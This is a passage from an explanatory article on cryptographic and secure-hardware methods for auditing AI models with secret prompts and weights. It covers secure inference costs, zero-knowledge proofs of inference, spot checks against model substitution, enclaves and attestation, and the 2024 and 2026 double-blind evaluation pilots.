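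In an audit with secret prompts, the developer can't check in advance whether the prompts stay within range, and prompts about exploiting software flaws may differ a lot from ordinary text. If a prompt falls outside the range, the model may produce nonsense. The auditor could mistake this for a lack of ability and underestimate how dangerous the model is.

The ranges also vary within a model. Yu and colleagues found that the scores entering softmax spanned less than 64 in 31 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, but more than 105 in the last. *MOAI* reports that encryption made almost no difference to Llama-3-8B's results on GLUE, a set of language tests. But *MOAI*'s method failed when Yu and colleagues tried it on five other datasets, because it uses a maximum score fixed in advance, which was too small for these inputs.

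Yu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. They ran the models without encryption but replaced each non-linear function with its approximation. An earlier method, PEGASUS, raised perplexity by an average of 116% across four models, which would make the replies incoherent. Their own method raised it by 1.4% on average and 4.3% at most.

Even a small error could matter in a long reply, because the model bases each new token on the ones before it. In a hacking task, one wrong character can break a program. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) records the steps at which an encrypted model picks a different token from the original. But many models choose tokens partly at random, so a few changes may not affect the average score. The auditor could check this by running some public tasks with and without encryption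 and comparing the scores.

Some systems change the model more drastically. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 40 approximate the original model, 14 modify it, for instance by removing weights, and only 7 compute it exactly. A modified model's test score is weak evidence of how well the model on sale performs.

### What secure inference costs today

Published running times are hard to compare. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of the 62 systems they studied and found only one pair with directly comparable published results. In that case, one team had deliberately reimplemented the other's system. The figures below therefore show roughly how long such systems take to run, but not which is best.

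| Source | Task | Time | Hardware | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B generates one token | 5.2–6.8 minutes | One A100 GPU | Two |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | 94.5 s | One H100 GPU | Two |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | 21.6 s | Eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | Two |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | 366 s | One H100 GPU | Two |
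| *Cerium* | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | 43 s | Eight B200 GPUs | Two |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B processes 64 tokens | 10.6 s, plus 160 GB of keys | Two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | Two and a dealer |

Processing a prompt is much faster per token than generating a reply, because the model can process all the prompt's tokens together. On a single B200, *Cerium* takes 241 seconds to process an encrypted prompt, about 12,000 times as long as the 0.02 seconds the same GPU takes without encryption.

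Even results for the same system can differ. *Cachemir* reports 1.61 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B, while Yu and colleagues measured at least 8.16 minutes with the same system and type of GPU. The two papers share several authors, so the gap probably comes from differences in set-up. Both teams timed the parts of the model separately and added up the results.

Choosing the next token can add to the computation. The system in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* makes this choice under encryption, so the client can stay offline until the reply is complete. It takes 544 seconds per token with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model far smaller than Llama-3-8B.

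Das and colleagues also estimated the cost for larger models, based on one system of each main type: SIGMA (function secret sharing), PUMA (secret sharing among three parties), BumbleBee (secret sharing combined with homomorphic encryption) and NEXUS (homomorphic encryption only).

| System | Parties | Time per token, 7–13 billion parameters | Traffic per token | Estimate for 70 billion | Estimate for 405 billion |
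|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two and a dealer | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys | 115 s | 6.4 minutes |
| PUMA | Three | 164 s | 2.1 GB | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | Two | 14 minutes | 5.6 GB | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS, one prompt | Two | 28 minutes (estimate) | Not given | 4 hours | 23 hours |
| NEXUS, 32 prompts at once | Two | 52 s per prompt | Not given | 7.6 minutes | 44 minutes |

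SIGMA is the fastest, but its time excludes delivery of the keys. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the keys for one token would total about 1.4 TB and take 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. The three systems that exchange messages throughout the run would send 18 to 58 GB per token, which alone would take 24 to 77 minutes over a connection of 100 megabits per second.

These estimates go well beyond what anyone has tested. The largest run under full cryptographic protection that Das and colleagues found was in 2024, on a model with 13 billion parameters. The largest commercial models have more than a trillion.

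Many of those models run fast without encryption partly because they use a mixture of experts, in which each token goes through only some of the weights. In secure inference, a developer that sees which experts the model uses learns something about the prompt. Running all the experts would hide the choice but lose the speed advantage. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead selects the chosen expert's weights in secret and runs only that expert, which allowed a model 63 times larger to run in 15.2 times the time.

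Most of these systems also assume more trust than an audit might allow. Of the 62 in the review, 55 assume semi-honest parties and only 4 protect against malicious ones, which takes considerably more computing resources. Most also assume both sides know the model's architecture, which developers may want to keep secret.

### TRUCE, a test of secret models on secret questions

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform built at Microsoft Research India for testing a secret model on a secret test set. It offers several methods, including secure inference with SIGMA, in which the model's owner and the test set's owner each provide a machine and the two machines run the model together. The system can also compare the answers with the answer key in secret, so that only the final score is revealed.

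They tried it with Llama 2-7B, an open model, on 5,153 passages from LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Each machine had one H100 GPU.

| | Without protection | With secure inference |
|---|---|---|
| Time per passage | 0.053 s | 12.27 s |
| Time for all 5,153 passages | 4.6 minutes | 17.6 hours |
| Data sent | 26 GB | 199,000 GB |

The secure version took about 230 times as long, but it could still finish the test in less than a day. The amount of data exchanged is a bigger obstacle. The two machines had a 24-gigabit connection, and sending the same data at 100 megabits per second would take six months. Secure hardware, which the platform also supports, took only 0.054 seconds per passage.

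The test was also unusually easy for secure inference, because the model had to predict only one word per passage and the grading was simple. In the hacking test, by contrast, the auditor has to run the programs the model writes, so it would need to see the replies.

This type of system has improved modestly since then. In Ma and colleagues' tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 64 tokens, SIGMA took 10.9 seconds and their own system took 8.9.

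### Public and partly public weights

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol that lets a client use a much larger model, Llama 2-70B, with only 179 MB of local storage instead of the 140 GB needed to run it alone. Two servers run the model, and neither learns anything about the prompt as long as they don't share information with each other. The client can check the result even if both servers are malicious. The protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, and the servers do no more work than they would running the model normally.

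But this protocol only hides the prompt. The weights of Llama 2-70B are public, so both servers can have a full copy.

Public weights make the calculation much easier. In the earlier example, suppose both sides know that w = 5 and only x = 7 is secret. Each side can multiply its own part of x by 5. The side with 60 gets 300, or 0 modulo 100, and the side with 47 gets 235, or 35 modulo 100. These add up to 35, the right answer, with no triple and no messages. If w is secret too, neither side can do this multiplication alone, so a developer that won't release its weights can't use this shortcut.

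Another way to save time is to encrypt only part of the model. In *PrivDNN*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for a small set of "core" neurons without which the network performs badly. The developer encrypts these and sends the whole network to the data's owner, which in an audit would be the auditor. The auditor runs the unencrypted part as usual. It multiplies the encrypted neurons' outputs by random numbers and sends the results to the developer, which decrypts and returns them. The auditor then removes the random numbers and continues. This cut time and memory by up to 97% in tests on image-recognition networks.

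The auditor gets most of the weights this way. Ren and colleagues assume it lacks the data to train a replacement for the missing part. That assumption seems risky for a language model, because much suitable training text is public and training that part may take far less computation than training the whole model.

Das and colleagues mention FLUTE, which runs a 70-billion-parameter model with partial encryption, but they don't count it as a record because its protection is weaker. They also report that researchers have recovered weights from systems that only shuffle them. Developers of frontier models are unlikely to accept either kind of protection.

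### The price of a whole audit

How long an audit takes depends mainly on how much the model has to write. The following estimates multiply the number of prompts by the tokens per reply and the time per token, which Yu and colleagues measured at 5.2 minutes for Llama-3-8B. For multiple-choice questions, the estimates instead use You and colleagues' figure of 94.5 seconds for reading a 128-token prompt, and leave out the small final step of turning the model's last internal numbers into an answer.

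| Test | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Paternity test | 25 comparisons | 3.4 ms per side |
| 1,000 multiple-choice questions | 1,000 × 94.5 s | 26 hours on one GPU |
| 1,000 prompts with 500-token replies | 1,000 × 500 × 5.2 minutes | 4.9 years on one GPU |
| 1,000 hacking tasks with 100,000 tokens each | 1,000 × 100,000 × 5.2 minutes | 990 years on one GPU |

Generating one token takes about as long as running the paternity test 90,000 times. The test compares 25 pairs of fragments, while the model does about 8 billion multiplications per token.

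A multiple-choice audit of a model this size is already practical. Generating the 500-token replies would be expensive but possible, because the developer can process many prompts at once. It would take 1.8 days on 1,000 GPUs and cost about $87,000, assuming $2 per GPU-hour.

Larger models would need much more time and storage. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues' estimate for SIGMA implies that one pair of machines would take 1.8 years to produce the same replies. The keys would take up 700,000 TB, because every token needs new ones.

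The hacking tasks would take too long even with the 8-billion-parameter model. An AI agent may write 100,000 tokens as it tries commands and reads the results. At 5.2 minutes per token, one task would take almost a year. Running the 1,000 tasks in parallel wouldn't shorten that time, because the model has to finish each token before starting the next.

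## How can the auditor know that the deployed model is the one tested?

Secure inference can't stop a developer from supplying a safer model for the test than the one it sells, and neither could the imaginary intermediary T. Testing through an API has the same weakness, because the auditor sees only the text the model returns.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies model substitution, in which API providers secretly swap the advertised model for a cheaper one. In an audit, the motive for a swap would more likely be to hide a dangerous ability or a safety problem.

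Statistical tests can sometimes detect that a provider has substituted a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes one that measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. When a substitute answered 10% of the requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that ran the advertised model. But the tester needs a copy of the advertised model to run this test, and an auditor of a closed model doesn't have one. Also, no analysis of the replies the auditor receives can show what other customers receive.

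Cryptography offers a remedy in three steps:

1. Before the test, the developer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. With its test answers, the developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced them. Such a proof convinces the auditor that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.
3. Once the model is on sale, the developer supplies evidence that the same committed model is answering customers.

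### Committing to the weights

The simplest commitment is a hash of the weight file and a secret random number combined. The hash commits the developer to that file, and the random number stops outsiders from testing guesses about the file, such as that the developer has secretly used an open model.

Checking a hash normally requires the whole file, so most systems use a Merkle tree, which lets the developer reveal one piece at a time. The developer cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the results in pairs until only one value, the root, is left. With four blocks and a hash function H, the root is

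H( H(H(b₁), H(b₂)), H(H(b₃), H(b₄)) ).

To show that b₃ belongs to the committed file, the developer reveals b₃, H(b₄) and H(H(b₁), H(b₂)). The auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the published one. For a file of a million blocks, this takes only 20 extra hashes.

### Proving that a network ran correctly

To build a proof, the developer runs the model as usual and keeps every intermediate number. The developer then commits to these numbers and proves that each follows from the earlier ones. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes in detail how this works for a transformer.

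The calculation has to be exact, but ordinary inference rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,010. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and has a fixed rule for every rounding.

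The auditor could check the matrix products by repeating them, but that would take the weights and a lot of computing. A method called sumcheck avoids both. Suppose the model multiplies the inputs 2 and 3 by the weights 5 and 4 and adds the products, which gives 22. The developer draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. A(t) = 2 + t is 2 at t = 0 and 3 at t = 1, and W(t) = 5 − t is 5 at t = 0 and 4 at t = 1. Multiplying the two lines gives

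P(t) = (2 + t)(5 − t) = 10 + 3t − t².

1. The developer claims that the total is 22 and sends P.
2. The auditor checks that P(0) + P(1) = 10 + 12 = 22.
3. The auditor picks a random t, say 7, and calculates P(7) = −18.
4. The developer proves from its commitments that A(7) = 9 and W(7) = −2, and the auditor checks that these multiply to −18.

A developer that claimed a total of 23 would have to send a different P. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two values of t, and Solberg's system picks t from about 2^124 values, so a false total almost never passes the check. For longer sums, the two sides repeat the procedure, and each round halves the number of terms. A sum of a million products takes 20 rounds.

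Non-linear steps such as softmax, which are slow in secure inference, become table lookups. A public table lists the correct output for each possible input, and the developer proves that each input-output pair it recorded is in the table.

The arithmetic is modulo a prime, so a false result can pass as correct. Modulo 23, for example, a developer could claim that 5 × 5 = 2, because 25 and 2 leave the same remainder. The proof must therefore also show that the numbers stay too small to wrap around. Solberg's prime, about 2^31, is large enough for a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers, which reaches at most about 2^29.

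The auditor doesn't have to be present to pick t. Both sides can derive it by hashing all the messages up to that point, and the developer can't control the hash. This produces a file that anyone can check later.

Values such as W(7) = −2 reveal a little about the weights. Solberg's proofs disclose such values, so they aren't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would be enough to work out the weights. Zero-knowledge systems mask these values with random numbers.

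### How fast the proofs are

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype zero-knowledge system built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It is meant to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, 2026).

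The table compares FlashProve with Solberg's system and with zkLLM, a 2024 system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses as a baseline.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s | No |
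| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | About 9 s | 18.8 MB | 17 s | Yes |

FlashProve's proving time is an average for batches of 24 requests on one H100 GPU. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. The commitment takes another 39 minutes, once per model, and covers about 16 million requests.

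At this rate, proofs for 1,000 prompts with 500-token replies would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU. Secure inference would take 4.9 years to produce the same replies from a model with only 8 billion parameters. Proofs are so much faster because the developer computes on unencrypted data. That data includes the prompts, so a zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the auditor but lets the developer see the test set.

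An auditor that needs both kinds of secrecy has to combine the methods. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes using private inference itself to check which model ran. Its protocols work with either secret sharing or homomorphic encryption, and are open to different attacks depending on which is used.

FlashProve's proofs also cover less than the figures suggest. Solberg, whose system competes with it, points out that by default each proof checks only the model's most likely next token after the text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as complete. Solberg's proofs cover the whole reply, including the sampling and where the model stopped.

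Both systems produce proofs for a whole-number version of the model, which may not behave like the one on sale. The two versions of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token only 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the original on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Test scores can change less: Solberg's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. The developer could remove the mismatch by selling the whole-number version. With 32 requests at a time, that version of Qwen2.5-32B generated text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version.

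Proofs cannot yet cover long agent tasks. FlashProve's tests used 1,024 tokens. The longest text Solberg proved had 16,384 tokens, and the proof took 398 seconds and used 72 of the GPU's 96 GiB of memory. A hacking attempt of 100,000 tokens would need much more, because the work in the attention steps grows with the square of the length.

### Checking what customers receive

A proof about the test answers doesn't show which model customers get. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) adds a challenge procedure to check this. The developer first publishes a proof of its model's test results, and can later be challenged to prove that an answer it has given came from the same weights.

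Proving every reply would multiply the developer's computing costs, but a random sample may be enough. If FlashProve had to prove one reply in 10,000, it would add less than 1% to the GPU time. Suppose the developer uses a different model for 1% of its replies. The chance that 300 randomly chosen replies include at least one of these is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

The developer must not know in advance which replies it will have to prove came from the tested model, or it could use that model for those replies alone. To prevent this, an auditor could send ordinary-looking requests from customer accounts and ask for the proofs afterwards.

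A commitment to the weights doesn't fix everything that affects how the model behaves. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways in which a provider could cut its costs unnoticed. The provider could replace the weights or alter them, for example by storing them with less precision. It could also leave the weights unchanged but drop earlier parts of a conversation, reduce the time the model spends reasoning, or change the system prompt (hidden instructions that the model reads before the user's text). A developer could likewise have its model tested with a cautious system prompt and sell it without one. Song's commitment therefore also fixes the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens.

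Song also avoids the whole-number version. The developer runs the normal model, commits to a record of the calculation, and later proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within normal rounding error. If a share σ of the calculation is wrong, the chance that k samples all miss it is (1 − σ)^k. With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, this is 2^−105, so a developer that tried to pass the check 2^64 times with such a calculation would almost certainly fail every time.

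The weakness is the default threshold, σ = 0.5, which would let a provider skip almost half of the calculation and still pass. Song argues that this is strict enough to catch common ways of saving money, because switching to a cheaper model changes nearly all of the calculation. It seems too lenient for a safety audit, where a few changed tokens could turn an answer into a refusal. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the cost by a factor of about 6.6.

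The system is also at an early stage. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song has not yet proved that this faster version is fully zero-knowledge.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* presents a spot check that needs much less computation. The developer commits to the record in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a single path through the network, which the client checks in 12.4 milliseconds. But each proof contains the weights along that path, so a developer with secret weights would reveal some of them with each proof.

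### A high score on the audit data only

A correct proof can be misleading even when the model sold is the one tested. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model could be certified at over 99% accuracy on the audit data yet score under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution.

The proof in such a case is valid, but it covers only the audit data. Luck and colleagues explain that most definitions of security for these schemes guarantee the committed model's stated accuracy only on a fixed audit dataset S, while the auditor wants to know its accuracy on the distribution D from which S came. To close this gap between behaviour in the audit and behaviour after deployment, they formulate new definitions designed for model certification. They also give a protocol template, which others can adapt, and prove that it meets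 the definitions.

If the developer commits to the model before the auditor draws the test items at random from D, the developer can't have prepared the model for those items. A model with a true accuracy of 30% would answer all 20 of 20 fresh questions correctly with a probability of 0.3^20, or about 1 in 29 billion.

This gives the auditor another reason to keep its 1,000 prompts secret. In a proof system the developer sees the prompts during the test, so the auditor can rely on them only once. To test the next model, the auditor needs either new prompts or a secure computation that never reveals them to the developer.

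### Sharing the work of an evaluation

Fresh test items cost money, and so does grading the replies, especially when experts do it. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, shift most of the grading to the developer without requiring the auditor to trust the developer.

The developer claims that its model succeeds on a certain share of cases drawn from D. The two sides set two limits. If the claim is within ε_c of the true share, an honest developer should pass. If it is off by more than ε_f, the auditor should reject it. The gap between the limits is

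g = ε_f − ε_c.

The auditor then has to evaluate on the order of 1/g cases, and the developer on the order of 1/g². With limits of 1 and 3 percentage points, g is 0.02, so 1/g is 50 and 1/g² is 2,500. These formulas leave out constant factors, and a real audit would need more cases. With 2,500 cases, chance alone typically shifts the result by about one percentage point.

The simplest version works as follows:

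1. The auditor sends the developer 2,500 random cases.
2. The developer runs the model on all of them and returns a 1 for each success and a 0 for each failure.
3. The auditor checks that the average is close to the claimed share.
4. The auditor picks some of the cases at random and evaluates them itself.

A developer whose claim is too far off has to falsify about 2% of the results to make the average match the claim. If the auditor rechecks 50 cases, it has a 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, chance of finding a false result. With 150 cases, the chance is 95%. Without the developer's help, the auditor would have to evaluate on the order of 1/g² cases itself.

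The protocol assumes that the auditor can query the model and that the developer doesn't change it during the audit. A commitment and zero-knowledge proofs could guarantee this for a closed model. If the developer returns all its results before learning which replies the auditor will recheck, it would have to prove only those 150.

Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor still has to draw on the order of 1/g² cases, unless the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. The method therefore reduces the grading but not the number of test items that must be written. If a program can generate the items from a random number, the auditor needs to generate only about 1/g items, since the developer can generate the rest. The random number should come from a source that neither side controls, such as a lottery draw.

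Grading can also be a matter of opinion. Suppose the two sides may disagree completely on a share ρ of the cases and by at most γ on the others. Their average disagreement is then at most

κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ,

and the protocol works only if g is greater than 2κ. If they disagree on 0.5% of cases and agree on the rest, κ is 0.005. With g = 0.02, the auditor's work rises from the order of 50 cases to 200, and the developer's from 2,500 to 10,000. If they disagree on 1%, the method fails at this level of precision. Human graders may well disagree on 5% of replies when they judge whether a reply is harmful, and then g would have to be above 10 percentage points.

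### PrivaDE, a complete pipeline

*PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these parts in one system. It was designed to let a model's owner find out how useful a dataset would be before buying it, when neither side wants to show the other what it has. In an audit, the developer would be the model's owner and the auditor the data's owner.

Both sides first commit to their inputs. The data's owner then chooses a small representative sample, because running the model on all the data would take too long. A sample counts as representative if at least a fraction 1 − δ of the data points lie within a distance d of some point in the sample. To check this, the model's owner picks data points at random, and the data's owner proves in zero knowledge that each lies within d of a point in the sample. A developer could use the same method to check that an auditor hadn't picked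 only the hardest cases.

Next, the two sides run the model on the sample, using a zero-knowledge proof to show that the calculation was correct. They feed the predictions into a secure computation that outputs a single score. The score combines the size of the model's errors, how uncertain its predictions are, and how varied the data is. An auditor could replace this formula with plain accuracy, since the protocol works with any formula the parties agree on.

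The system is secure against malicious parties. It can also hold a deposit from each side and keep the deposit of a side that quits early, which would discourage a developer from stopping when it sees a bad result. A run took as little as 45 seconds for LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and under 15 minutes for models with millions of parameters. These times exclude advance preparation.

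Some of this speed comes from shortcuts that suit a data market better than an audit. The model's owner can replace the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it, but an auditor would then be testing the imitation instead of the model being sold. The owner also cuts the network into three parts and reveals the middle one, so less of the calculation needs protection. Wong and colleagues accept this limited leak, but a frontier developer probably wouldn't. The models are also thousands of times smaller than those behind today's chatbots.

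A dishonest participant could still commit to invented data. Wong and colleagues suggest signatures from the original source or a trusted authority, much like the drug regulator's signatures in the genetic tests.

### Does the test measure the right thing?

A proof can establish that a committed model solved exactly 712 of the auditor's 1,000 tasks, but not that those tasks measure the ability to exploit software flaws. The proof would be just as valid if a third of the answer keys were wrong. The model might also do well on short exercises and badly on real software, or the other way round.

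Drawing the items at random from D doesn't help if D is the wrong distribution. Couteau and colleagues note that evaluations are rarely meant to show how a model performs on computer-generated cases, even though those are the easiest to check. For questions of safety and ethics, people may not agree on which answers are correct.

The paternity test could rely on evidence from laboratories that matching fragments identify a father. An auditor has to gather comparable evidence for its own test separately, for instance by comparing models' scores with how well the same models do against real software.

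## Can secure hardware do the job instead?

Secure inference would take years to run a long audit, and zero-knowledge proofs are much faster but let the developer see the prompts. Secure hardware avoids both problems. The developer and the auditor send their secrets to a computer that neither can look into, and it runs the model at close to normal speed. This computer replaces the imaginary intermediary T, but both sides have to trust the company that made its chips.

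### What an enclave protects

Cloud customers can encrypt their files and messages, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it, and whoever operates the computer can then read its memory. An enclave is a protected part of the computer that the operator can't read. *Double Blind Evals*, the paper on Google DeepMind's 2026 pilot, explains that when an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The key stays in a part of the chip that no software can read, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops.

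Early enclaves had too little memory for a language model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) explains that newer types, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, can hold a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. These can also work with GPUs that have similar protection, such as Nvidia's H100.

Encrypted memory stops the operator from reading the data inside the enclave, but it can't stop the enclave's own software from leaking that data. A program inside might send the prompts to the developer, or an administrator might be able to log in and change the code. The auditor therefore needs to know exactly what software the enclave is running before sending it anything.

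### How attestation works

Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which software an enclave is running. The manufacturer builds unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for each chip's public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. *Double Blind Evals* divides the process into three parts:

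1. **Measurement.** As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. The chip signs a report containing these hashes.
2. **Reproducible builds.** A hash doesn't tell the auditor what the software does. The auditor also needs the public source code and a build process that always turns the same source into exactly the same file. Anyone can then build the software, hash it and compare the result with the report.
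3. **Verification.** Each side checks the signature and the hashes before releasing any data. It also sends a random number that the report must include, which prevents the operator from presenting an old report. The report contains a public key created inside the enclave, and each side uses it to set up an encrypted connection that only this enclave can read.

Suppose the developer adds a line of code that makes the application save every prompt to an outside file. The application's hash changes, so the report no longer matches what the auditor expects, and the auditor doesn't send its prompts. A single outsider who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose the change, so the auditor doesn't have to do the rebuilding.

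Nobody outside the chip maker can check the lowest layers this way, because the processor's firmware is closed source. The report includes the firmware version, so the auditor can refuse a chip with outdated firmware. The firmware is also the same for every customer, which makes it hard for an operator to use it against one auditor.

### The 2026 pilot

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside auditors had used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model from 2025 whose weights are secret.

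The first auditor, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used prompts from a reserve that no model had processed. The reserve belongs to AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons, and the prompts covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a test with its own unpublished prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

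The enclave combined an Intel processor with one H100 GPU on Google Cloud. PySyft, an open-source program from the non-profit OpenMined, handled the exchange:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor gathers the prompts and the code that runs the test.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
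3. Both sides request the attestation report and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version, such as a fake model or invented prompts, for the other to practise on.
5. Both sides upload their real data and code. They can black out secret parts of the code.
6. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand. It then shuts down.

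In the AILuminate test, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's replies. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the replies, and the auditors didn't see the weights.

T's users both know the function it computes, but here some of the code is blacked out, because the developer's code contains trade secrets and the auditor's code may reveal its method. Most code for neural networks consists of calls to public functions, such as one that adds two lists of numbers, so the secret is which functions the developer calls and in what order. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden lines call only functions on an approved list, which leaves out anything that could send data over a network. The auditor then knows that the hidden code can't send the auditor's prompts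 away, without knowing what the code computes.

The auditor can hide parts of its own code under the same rule. But the rule doesn't cover the agreed result, so the auditor could still try to use hidden grading code to encode information about the weights in a score.

*Double Blind Evals* gives no scores, so the pilot is evidence that the procedure works from start to finish, but not of how safe Gemini is or whether the model behaved normally in the enclave. The paper puts the computing overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 blog post by Nvidia, which makes the GPU, and not from the pilot. It is still plausible, since the TRUCE platform's test of Llama 2-7B ran only about 2% slower in secure hardware.

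### How much the auditors still had to trust Google

An ordinary enclave still requires some trust. *Double Blind Evals* argues that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to work together to read the data or fake the result, and that a user who thinks this unlikely can rely on the enclave. The paper also lists three ways the pilot fell short of the full design.

Some of Gemini's code used Google's own functions, and replacing them with functions from open libraries would have taken too much engineering. AVERI couldn't inspect all of this code, and the approved list couldn't cover it. Google told AVERI about the problem, and AVERI accepted it.

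Outsiders could also only partly check the operating system. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and they have validated the build process. But nobody outside Google can reproduce the individual builds, because each requires Google's private signing keys.

Finally, Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report, so the auditors had to trust Google's word that the enclave was genuine.

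These gaps are more serious in combination. A cloud provider usually has little reason to spy on a particular customer, but here the provider was also the developer whose model was under test. If Google had been determined to read the prompts, it would have had more ways to try than a neutral host. The pilot seems more convincing as a safeguard against accidents, because it keeps the prompts out of the logs of Google's ordinary API, from which someone might later add them to training data by mistake.

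### The 2024 trial

OpenMined had already tried a similar procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes this trial, which used nothing secret. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's test.

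This trial was better arranged than the later pilot in one respect, because the model's owner controlled neither the enclave, which ran on Microsoft's cloud, nor the verification of its attestation, which Microsoft and Nvidia carried out. Trask and colleagues note that any organisation both sides trust could run the verification service.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the model took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time preparing, reviewing and approving the code. The participants wanted something as simple as the lock icon that shows a website's connection is secure.

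Two years later, *Double Blind Evals* still names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. A real audit would involve far more code than the 2024 trial, and a mistake in the review could expose either side's secrets. Standard software shared by many auditors would help, because experts could examine it once and each new audit would only require checking its hash. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind, and the results will inform voluntary standards.

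### What "cryptographic guarantee" means here

Isaac and colleagues write that Google's system can "cryptographically verify" that the prompts and weights stay private. This verification depends on different assumptions from secure inference, where the developer's machines handle only masked or encrypted numbers. With secure inference, reading the prompt would mean breaking the encryption, no matter who built the machines.

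Encryption protects data on its way into an enclave and while it sits in memory. But the processor decrypts the data to work on it, as Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* explains. While the data is decrypted, only the chip's design keeps the operator from seeing it.

The signature on an attestation report likewise shows only that someone with a certified key signed the hashes. Normally only a genuine chip has such a key. If a chip's secrets leaked, or the manufacturer mishandled its certification keys, an attacker could sign a report for software that wasn't running, and the signature would still pass every mathematical check.

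Secure hardware may be good enough for most commercial audits. Chip makers sell enclaves to many customers with valuable secrets and would lose business if they helped someone break in. But a government testing a model from a rival country might reasonably refuse to rely on that country's chip makers.

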